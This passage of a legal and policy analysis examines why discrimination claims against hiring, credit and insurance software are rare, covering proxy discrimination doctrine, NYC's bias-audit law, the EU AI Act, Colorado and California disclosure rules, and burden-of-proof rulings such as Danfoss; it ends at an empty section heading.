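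The June ruling in *Mobley* may help applicants in other states, because many software companies have their headquarters in California. If higher courts uphold it, a person rejected for a job in Texas could sue a Californian vendor under California law, but the ruling would not help her against a vendor based in Texas.

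## Would claims succeed if the model were open to inspection?

The applicants suing Workday have spent much of their case trying to find out what its software did. If secrecy is the main obstacle, claims should succeed where nobody disputes which factors the defendant used. In the few such cases, claimants have won when the formula contained a protected characteristic. Most hiring tools contain only proxies for those characteristics, which are much harder to challenge in court.

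### Two cases with known factors

The Finnish case against Svea Ekonomi began in July 2015, when the company refused credit to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to explain the refusal, then said that a scoring service had rated him. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year.

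The scoring system calculated how common bad credit records were in each population group and gave fewer points to groups where they were more common. The man had no record of missed payments, so his points came from his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Once the ombudsman knew this, nobody needed statistics to show discrimination, because a woman or a native Swedish speaker who was otherwise identical would have got the credit.

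In March 2018 Finland's equality tribunal banned the practice and threatened Svea Ekonomi with a €100,000 fine if it continued. The company had cited economic reasons, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Men in Finland do default more often than women, but this didn't justify the scoring because the tribunal treated it as direct discrimination. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

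The claim also depended on Finnish law, which goes beyond the EU directives by banning discrimination in lending based on age, language and "other personal characteristics". In a country whose law went no further than the directives, three of the four factors would probably have been lawful.

European insurers openly priced by sex until a 2011 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, usually called *Test-Achats* after the Belgian consumer association that brought the case. *Injustice by generalization*, a commentary on the ruling, explains that two Belgian men had to pay more for life insurance than women of the same age. An EU directive required equal premiums but let member states exempt insurers if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down this exemption with effect from 21 December 2012.

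The exemption therefore required accuracy, but the Court still struck it down. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, sees the ruling as a sharp turn away from the view that insurers may use almost any criterion with actuarial support. But the Court ruled on a narrow ground. Insurance Europe points out in *Reaction to European gender ruling* (2012) that the judges objected to the exemption having no time limit and did not decide whether fundamental rights require equal premiums.

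Customers had known for years that insurers charged men and women differently, but they had no claim while the exemption stood. Removing it didn't equalise prices either. British men paid 20% more than women for car insurance before the ban and 27% more in August 2017, according to figures from the price-comparison site comparethemarket.com in Motoring Research's *Car insurance gender gap GROWS since EU equality directive*. This doesn't prove that insurers broke the law, since men may drive more or own cars that cost more to repair. But it shows that removing one field from a pricing model can change little.

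### Is a proxy direct or indirect discrimination?

*Algorithmic discrimination*, a review focused on American law, lists gaps in employment history among the proxies that hiring software might use. Suppose an inspection finds that the invented employer's tool rejects every applicant who has had a career break and passes a third of the rest. Suppose also that 10% of the men and 40% of the women have had a break.

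| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 500 apply, 0 pass | 2,000 apply, 0 pass |
| Without a career break | 4,500 apply, 1,500 pass | 3,000 apply, 1,000 pass |
| Total | 30% pass | 20% pass |

This rule alone produces the familiar pass rates, even though the tool treats a man and a woman with the same CV identically. A claimant would want to argue that the rule is direct discrimination, because the employer could then hardly ever justify it.

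British courts would probably disagree. They require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. Their classic example is *James v Eastleigh* (1990), about a swimming pool that was free for people over the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. That rule could disadvantage only men. The career-break rule rejects 500 men as well as 2,000 women, so it would be indirect discrimination.

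The EU Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it held that banning all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination, but that banning only large signs could be, since some religions require a head covering. A ban on large signs would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) look for the principle behind such rulings in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. They propose that a claimant should have to show that the proxy is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, and that the model used it in a way that significantly influenced her result. A strong correlation isn't enough to establish the link. In their reading, courts ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person "but for" the characteristic. A gay couple in a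 country without same-sex marriage would be married but for their sexual orientation, so a credit score that rewards marriage directly discriminates against them.

A woman who took a break to give birth would not have taken it but for her sex, whereas a woman who took a year off to travel might have done so whatever her sex. A rule against all career breaks therefore looks like indirect discrimination. But if inspection showed that the tool marked down only breaks the length of a typical maternity leave, the claimant could argue that it was really penalising pregnancy, which EU law treats as inseparable from sex.

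The tool might also single out mothers by combining fields that look harmless separately. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys. Having attended the school is weak evidence of a person's sex, but everyone above a certain age who attended is a man. Nobody yet knows how complicated a combination the courts will accept.

They tried a simple test for such links on 1994 American census data covering 48,842 people. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.27 as a stand-in for sex. Yet of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband", all but one were men. An auditor who looked only at the overall score could miss this, so the model needs checking for each value, such as "husband", separately.

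Scholars disagree about how far direct discrimination reaches. In *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) reasons that an algorithm can easily avoid direct discrimination by ignoring protected characteristics, and expects indirect discrimination to matter more. In *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, Parviainen (2024) describes this as the dominant view, partly because indirect discrimination seems easier to prove. Parviainen argues, however, that direct discrimination protects applicants better and can cover some proxies. Parviainen also suggests that a claimant might be able to show that the protected characteristic determined the decision even if nobody can identify the proxy.

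The Court of Justice accepted something similar in *CHEZ* (2015), about a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The court held that the policy could be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though it also affected people who weren't Roma, including the shopkeeper who complained. That reasoning depends on a motive, which a model trained on old hiring files doesn't have, so a court would have to look at what the model's developers knew and why they kept the proxy.

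The dominant view seems right for the invented employer's simple rule. Parviainen's approach is more promising for models that effectively reconstruct sex or pregnancy from several fields. An open model could help a claimant a lot in those cases, because she can't show the reconstruction from pass rates alone.

Even when a rule is published, it can be unclear whether it discriminates directly or indirectly. A Danish housing law targets areas where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) explains. An adviser to the Court thought this was direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, according to EU Law Analysis (2026). The Court said only that it might be direct or indirect, and left the decision to the Danish judges.

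American claimants have less to gain from this debate, because most proxies leave them with a disparate-impact claim anyway.

### The accuracy defence

If the career-break rule is indirect discrimination, the employer can try to justify it. Suppose its personnel files show that 70% of past recruits without a break performed well, compared with 60% of those with one. The employer will argue, correctly on these figures, that the tool is accurate.

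A European judge must also ask whether the rule is necessary and proportionate. If the 2,500 successful applicants all have no break and perform like past recruits, about 1,750 of them will do well. If the tool instead passed a quarter of the people in each group, about 1,690 would do well, and men and women would pass at the same rate. Compared with that alternative, the rule gives the employer about 60 more good candidates but passes 250 fewer women. A court could reasonably find that disproportionate, though the directives don't say how much accuracy an employer must give up.

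The gap between 70% and 60% may not mean that career breaks affect ratings. Suppose managers rated 80% of men and 55% of women as good performers, whether or not they had taken a break. If past recruits had the same mix as the applicants in the table, 60% of those without a break were men, so 70% of that group would have good ratings. Only 20% of those with a break were men, so 60% of that group would have good ratings. Career breaks would then predict ratings only because they are correlated with sex.

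To discover this, the claimant needs the performance ratings broken down by sex, which the model does not contain. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2015), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, applied the same idea to a car insurer's data. They compared prices from a formula that left sex out with prices from a benchmark that removed the effect of sex without letting other factors take its place. The two sets of prices differed for younger and older drivers, which suggests other factors were acting as proxies for sex in those groups.

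The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) draw a similar line for insurers after *Test-Achats*. Insurers may still use factors correlated with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". Engine size qualifies for car insurance, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but a driver's height or weight doesn't. Judges could usefully ask whether career breaks matter in their own right. An employer worried about out-of-date skills could test them directly, which would be a less discriminatory alternative.

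Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that the duty to justify already requires sound profiling methods, but that lawyers and computer scientists still have to develop the standards.

American employers may find it easier to defend against these claims if judges adopt the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, because the 60 extra candidates would probably satisfy its looser test.

### Thousands of correlated inputs

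A real model may use thousands of overlapping inputs. Suppose an applicant would have scored 65, but the tool deducts 8 points for her career break and another 8 for having fewer years of work. The pass mark is 60, so she fails with 49. Removing either deduction alone would raise her score only to 57, though she would pass if both were removed. The employer could truthfully say that she would not have got an interview even if the tool had ignored her career break.

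Courts can deal with this if they ask whether a factor had a significant influence, as Weerts and colleagues recommend, and look at related factors together. For indirect discrimination, the claimant may not have to separate the causes. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority staff were much less likely to pass a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain why. The employer could still show that a particular person had failed for some unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test.

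The difficulty can return when the employer responds. Carter (2024) argues in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* that causation is mainly a problem in indirect discrimination cases after the burden of proof has shifted, because the defendant can then attribute the gap to factors unrelated to discrimination. In the table above, men and women without a career break pass at the same rate, as do men and women with one. An expert who compares only people with similar careers will therefore report that the tool treats the sexes equally. That calculation is correct, but it assumes that the employer may use career breaks at all, which is the point in dispute.

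Searching a complex model for hidden proxies also produces false alarms. If an expert tests 1,000 unrelated inputs for a link with sex, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, about 50 will appear linked by chance. Testing every pair of inputs would produce about 25,000 more. Statistical corrections can reduce these false alarms, but they make weak real links harder to detect.

Inspecting a simple system can show what drives its decisions. Parviainen recounts an audit which found that a CV-screening tool treated the name Jared and playing lacrosse at school as the strongest signs of a good employee. Tools built on large language models are harder to examine because their rules aren't readable and the same CV can get different answers. Parviainen considers testing them highly complicated, if not impossible. That seems too pessimistic about measuring results, since Gao and colleagues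 found gaps in such models, but fair about finding out why a gap exists.

### People the law does not protect

An open model may also reveal that the claimant has no discrimination claim. Suppose a lender's score marks down people who apply at 3 a.m., use an old phone or shop at discount stores. A woman who learns this may feel badly treated, but neither these habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic, so she would still have to link the score to her sex or ethnic origin.

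Xenidis and Senden (2020), in *EU non-discrimination law in the era of artificial intelligence*, warn that insurers' software could use tastes for certain sports or cars as a proxy for sex. A claim under existing law may succeed in that case. In other cases, the software may create groups that no one would recognise, such as people who scroll quickly and own a dog.

Sandra Wachter proposes extending protection to such groups in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). She argues that people have as little control in practice over belonging to a group that software has invented as they have over their ethnic origin, because they don't know that the group exists, what puts them in it or when its boundaries will move. She therefore thinks the law should pay more attention to whether people can understand and influence the criteria used to make important decisions about them.

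The objection to protecting every group is that anti-discrimination law would lose its focus. The law singles out sex, ethnic origin and similar traits because whole groups have been excluded over them for generations, which isn't true of dog owners. Every prediction sorts people into groups, so a law that protected all of them would require lenders and employers to justify every decision they make. Judges might then accept weak justifications, which could weaken protection against racism too.

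This objection is a convincing argument against protecting every group, but a weaker one against adding poverty. France has added place of residence and economic vulnerability to its list of protected grounds without abandoning the list. Data protection or consumer law might better address Wachter's concern about criteria that nobody can understand, because it can require sensible criteria whether or not a group has a history of exclusion. Parviainen suggests that job applicants could also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose list of grounds is open, but courts would have to accept that the Charter applies to hiring software.

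### Claims that fail whatever the evidence

Some defendants win even when the evidence is complete. The six cases in Stewart's collection that claimants lost despite full access failed because American law shields websites from liability for users' posts. But in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a Californian appeals court refused to apply that law to claims that Facebook's own tools had kept life insurance adverts from women and older people.

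In the United States, individuals can't sue a state for damages under the federal age discrimination statute (*Kimel v. Florida Board of Regents*, 2000), so a state university could use the same hiring tool as a private company without facing the same federal lawsuit. Individuals also can't sue over disparate impact under the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (*Alexander v. Sandoval*, 2001). A family could prove that a state's fraud software flags Black claimants twice as often as other claimants and still lose under that law if they couldn't show intent to discriminate.

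European law has gaps rather than broad immunities. The directive behind *Test-Achats* doesn't apply to advertising, and the Commission's guidelines accept that insurers may aim their adverts at one sex. EU law also leaves pricing by age and disability to the member states, so an insurer could publish its whole formula without giving older customers a claim under the directives.

### How much of the rarity would remain

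Opening a model to inspection helps only if somebody inspects it, and rejected applicants still wouldn't know they had a reason to. Dutch judges found no discrimination in the student-grant cases where the agency told the court about its risk profile. In Finland, the ombudsman believed other lenders scored customers in much the same way as Svea Ekonomi, but the Svea Ekonomi ruling hasn't led to many similar judgments.

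If everyone whom software unlawfully rejected learned how and why, most of them would still not complain, going by the reporting rates in the EU surveys. Good evidence might persuade some people that reporting is worthwhile, but even if the highest of those rates, 11%, doubled, nearly four in five would not complain.

Even so, there would be many times more cases than there are today. Claims like the one against Svea Ekonomi would mostly succeed, while the outcome of claims over proxies would depend on how much accuracy judges expect an employer or lender to give up. Secrecy therefore probably explains why there are almost no cases now, but discrimination lawsuits over software would still be uncommon without it.

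## Do rules that require disclosure in advance produce usable evidence?

Legislators in Europe and the United States have tried to reduce this secrecy by making organisations disclose facts about their software before anyone sues. There are four types of rule, and each helps a claimant at a different point.

| Type of rule | What it reveals | Which failure it could repair | What a claimant still lacks |
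|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That software plays a part in a decision | People don't know there is anything to ask about | Any sign of unequal treatment |
| Explanation | The software's role in one person's result | She can't name the criterion that hurt her | Other people's results |
| Published audit | Pass rates for each group | She can't show a gap, so she has no prima facie case | The cause of the gap |
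| Public register | Which systems exist and what they do | Lawyers, unions and journalists don't know what to investigate | Usually, the results |

Only a published audit would reveal the gap between men and women at the hypothetical employer. New York City was the first place to require such an audit.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers in the city from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

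If a tool selects people, the audit must give the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If it scores people, the audit must give the share of each group that scored above the median. The audit must also report each group's "impact ratio", the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. For women at the invented employer, it would be 0.67. A rejected applicant could read this on the employer's website, whereas the people suing Workday are still trying to get comparable figures after more than three years.

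The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law would still apply. It also doesn't require results by age or disability, so even a perfect audit would not have supplied the age comparison missing from the Workday case.

### How many employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits in autumn 2023. The students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

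These numbers come mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But a real applicant would probably have done no better, since the students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often confused the audits with privacy notices and diversity reports.

The study can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a score made up 34% of a decision and two other criteria 33% each, the law would apply. It would no longer apply if the employer cut the score to 32% and raised the others to 34% each, and nobody outside the company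 can see these weights.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

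The rules therefore don't help the applicant who most needs them. A notice is supposed to tell her that software was involved, but an employer that wrongly thinks it is exempt doesn't send one, so she doesn't know she may have something to complain about.

### What the published audits are worth

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, but the gap is very large.

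Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit has about 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations). If 2% of ratios were low and they varied independently, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing the sexes alone.

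Employers with bad results may also withhold them. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down an audit showing two ratios below 0.80, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

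Even an employer that follows the rules can publish a misleading figure. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 women rejected by the invented employer had left the question about sex blank. The auditor would see 4,000 women, 1,000 of them successful, and report a pass rate of 25% and a ratio of 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, though they admit this is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that the missing people resembled the rest, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.80.

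Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If a vendor combined the invented employer's 10,000 applicants with 90,000 from companies where the tool passed 30% of men and 30% of women, and half of the applicants were women, the women's pass rate would be 29% and the ratio 0.97. The employer's audit could then be evidence against a woman who sued. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to have published results from the same analyses.

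Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median is a poor test of a tool that picks only the best candidates. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average woman scores a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the average man. About 54% of men and 46% of women would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviewed only the top tenth, about 12% of men and 8% of women would get interviews, a ratio of 0.70, which reflects the decisions applicants actually faced.

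The rules allow test data when there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups, whatever the real tool does.

These flaws come partly from gaps in the city's rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to work out how they get access to the system, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

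### Enforcement and the reason to stay silent

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues note that the law gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit and gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to look for violations. Enforcement depends on complaints, and the department had received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary of an audit by the New York State Comptroller.

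In that audit, published in December 2025, the state's auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the auditors found 17. The department struggled most with employers that had disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

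The city promised improvements. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect tougher enforcement from the department in general, because it has a new commissioner and more money and staff. More inspectors could catch employers that plainly use a covered tool, but the inspectors would still have to establish how much weight each employer gave the tool's scores.

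The penalties are also small compared with the risk of publishing a bad audit. If an employer thinks the city has a 5% chance of catching it, its expected fine is at most about $27,000 a year. If posting a bad audit carried a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million, the expected cost would be $100,000. These probabilities are invented, but Wright and colleagues suspect that company lawyers reason this way. The EEOC has withdrawn from disparate-impact cases, which reduces the risk of federal enforcement, but applicants can still sue.

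Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on published audits, but it is a poor one because nobody measured the tools' pass rates before the law and there is no comparison city. The law produced very few audits, and few of those would help a claimant. We don't know whether employers quietly dropped or improved their worst tools.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains three of the four types of rule but doesn't require published audits. Its disclosure duties mostly apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits.

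Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using one at work. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is a much stronger incentive than New York's penalties.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, it applies even when a person made the decision based on the system's output. But the explanation covers only the claimant's own case.

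Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if things go wrong. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, and life and health insurers, but not ordinary private employers. Deployers send the results to a regulator and don't have to publish them in full. The assessment needn't include pass rates, so a welfare office could complete it without comparing how its tool treats different ethnic groups.

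Under Article 49, vendors must enter high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which the public will be able to search. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, with a summary of the assessment, but private employers don't have to. A union could therefore learn that a hiring tool is on the market, but not that a particular employer uses it.

The Act leaves companies less room than New York does to decide that they are exempt. A vendor can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance almost certainly profiles them, so the exception would not apply whether the score counts for 32% or 34% of the decision.

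Some of the most useful evidence will stay out of public view. Vendors must examine their training data for bias and keep technical documentation, including on potentially discriminatory effects, but they only have to show that documentation to the authorities. Equality bodies will be able to request documents under Article 77.

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Article 86 depends on the same list, so claimants probably can't rely on it any earlier. Tools on the market by that date are exempt from most of the requirements until their design changes significantly. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 and doesn't change it significantly could avoid those requirements for years.

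### Colorado and California

A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI systems, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the state, according to the National Law Review. In May the legislature replaced the law with one that drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on disclosure.

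From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require a company to tell people that it uses software that materially influences important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. That person can then ask for the tool's name, developer and version number, and the kinds of personal data it used.

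The version number may be the most valuable item for a discrimination claim, because it would help a claimant show that the employer used the model that outside researchers had tested. The law also helps claimants sue vendors. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination statutes, and it voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Companies must keep relevant records for three years.

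But Colorado's new law requires no statistics, and a company can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the person. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, by contrast, requires a European company to show the disputed material to a regulator or court. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's disclosure duties, and until 2030 must usually first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time post.

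The state was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sets out the main business complaints. These include the lack of time to prepare and a presumption about when software "materially influences" a decision, which the Chamber wants narrowed. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The definition matters because, as New York found, it determines how many companies disclose anything.

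California's new privacy rules take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two regimes. California requires more detail. The notice must describe the categories of data that affect the output and how the company uses the result, and people can later ask for the output and how the system produced it. But the rules cover only larger businesses or those that handle a lot of personal data, and only software that replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a reviewer understands its output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The invented employer's tool would be covered, because nobody looks at the 7,500 applications it rejects. Individuals can't sue over a missing notice, since California's privacy statute lets them sue only over data breaches.

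The state's employment rules may help claimants more. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They also make an employer's bias testing relevant in a discrimination case, including how thorough it was and how the employer responded to the results. A failure to test can therefore count against the employer.

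Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), employers may not rely solely on software to dismiss or discipline workers. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, and the worker must get a written notice describing the data used. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of its compliance costs and potential penalties. A dismissed worker will learn from the notice that she has something to ask about, but SB 947 doesn't help job applicants, whose claims are harder to start.

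Illinois put its notice duty in its discrimination statute. Since January 2026, an employer there that uses AI in hiring without telling applicants commits a civil rights violation, and applicants can pursue it themselves. This seems a better model than Colorado's, because enforcement doesn't depend on one public office having time to act.

### Government algorithms and public registers

Public bodies usually have fewer grounds for secrecy than companies, but courts have disagreed about how much they must reveal. Since 2016, France has required public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and to explain its main rules on request. Parliament made an exception for the university admissions platform, Parcoursup. The government published the code of the national system that matches students with places, but universities kept their methods for ranking applicants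 secret.

In February 2019, a court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to give the student union UNEF information about how it assessed applicants. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed that decision in June, holding that only applicants could ask for the criteria, and only those used in their own case. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted this restriction to protect the confidentiality of the teaching staff's deliberations, but required every university to publish its criteria after each admissions round and state how far it used algorithms to apply them.

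This condition helps potential claimants more than the union's defeat suggests. If a university published that it considered applicants' secondary schools, an equality body could use official statistics to start an indirect discrimination case without seeing any code. But the equality body wouldn't know how much weight the university gave to the school, and the information would come too late for that year's applicants.

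After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some were sent to distant provinces, or to a type of school they hadn't asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code, which it treated as an administrative document.

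In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of teachers because nobody could explain why the software had passed them over. It held that an algorithm used by the state must be understandable and fully reviewable by a judge. In December it added that such a system must not discriminate and that a human must be able to check its decisions. It also held that the software suppliers' confidentiality did not justify secrecy, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

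Unlike most people, the teachers could compare their rankings with those of colleagues who had done better, so they noticed the problem before they had the code. None of these rulings found that the software had disadvantaged a protected group, but a claimant who suspected this could now demand the rules from an Italian public body.

A register could alert people to systems that they would never notice themselves. Most of the lawyers who defended Dutch students against DUO hadn't known about its risk profile, and a public entry might have told them. The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since December 2022. But registers depend on public bodies to fill them in. Britain made entries mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but in November of that year the Guardian reported that none had added one since. New York City's annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools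 reached a record length in March 2026, but the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). An agency could easily leave off a system that it doesn't regard as an algorithm, such as DUO's three-criterion profile.

### Secrecy, gaming and the advantage of not knowing

Companies object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. That is a serious concern for source code or exact weights, which a competitor could copy, but a weak one for results by group. Nobody could rebuild the hypothetical employer's tool from the figures 30% and 20%.

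Another objection is that people will game a system they understand. If applicants learned that the tool marks down career breaks, some would hide theirs, and the employer would learn less about everyone. Fraud investigators have an even stronger case for secrecy. But this objection, too, applies to disclosing criteria and not pass rates, which applicants can't manipulate by reading them. A criterion that is easy to fake may also have been a poor measure of ability to begin with.

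Employers have more opportunity to game the results than applicants do, because they can choose whether to pool data and, in some cases, which cut-off to report. A rule that fixes these choices in advance would make audits more comparable, but it would disadvantage employers whose circumstances don't fit the standard format.

The hardest problem is that testing creates evidence against the company that does it. An employer that never compares its results for men and women has no unfavorable figure to disclose, and one that has its lawyers run the comparison may be able to keep it privileged, as Workday did. New York made this worse by requiring employers to publish the results but letting them decide whether they had to test.

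If legislators gave employers immunity for honest audits, more employers would publish results such as a ratio of 0.67, and regulators and researchers would learn more about the market. But a rejected applicant couldn't rely on those results in court. California's approach, in which a failure to test can count against the employer, gives employers a reason to produce evidence and keeps that evidence usable in court.

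Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all together and keep the old ones. This would stop companies from overwriting an unfavourable audit and make missing audits easier to spot. It would work much better if every employer using scoring software had to file, whatever weight it gave the score, because employers could then no longer avoid the duty by adjusting a weight that nobody else can see.

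## When does the burden of proof move to the deployer, and should secrecy move it?

Few employers publish figures on how their software treats different groups, so most claimants would have to go to court without them. This makes the burden of proof matter more than usual, because whoever carries it loses if the facts stay hidden. In the EU, the burden shifts to the defendant once the claimant establishes a prima facie case.

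National judges decide how much evidence a claimant needs to shift the burden of proof. Parviainen cites a test proposed by the legal scholars Farkas and O'Farrell, under which the claimant's facts must call for an explanation and discrimination must be a plausible one. A standard rejection email alone wouldn't meet this test. The Court of Justice has ruled several times on what should happen when the defendant holds the facts the claimant lacks.

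### A secret pay system

In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court let an employer's secrecy count against it. Danfoss, a Danish company, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees saw the amounts but not how the company had set them. Their union's figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85% more than women on average, but no woman could tell which quality accounted for her lower pay.

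Sand (2021), in *Proving discrimination*, quotes the Court's rule that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. Xenidis (2024), in *When computers say no*, quotes the reason, which is that women under a secret system can only show a difference in averages, so they would have no effective way to enforce equal pay if that were not enough.

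The invented employer's tool is as opaque as Danfoss's supplements. If the rejected applicant could prove the pass rates of 30% and 20%, she could argue from *Danfoss* that she doesn't have to find out whether career breaks or football clubs caused the gap. The Court didn't say how many people count as a relatively large number. If 80 men and 80 women pooled their results, and 24 of the men and 16 of the women had passed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. A judge who insisted on statistical significance would find her evidence insufficient, even though her sample was about the size of the Danish union's.

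In *Danfoss*, the Court also accepted that an employer could justify pay supplements for flexibility or training by showing that these mattered for an employee's particular duties. But if rewards for the quality of work systematically favoured men, the Court reasoned, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. A claimant could use this reasoning against a tool meant to find "good employees" in general. The argument is weaker for hiring, though, because the men and women who apply for a job may have different qualifications.

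### Applicants who asked about their rivals

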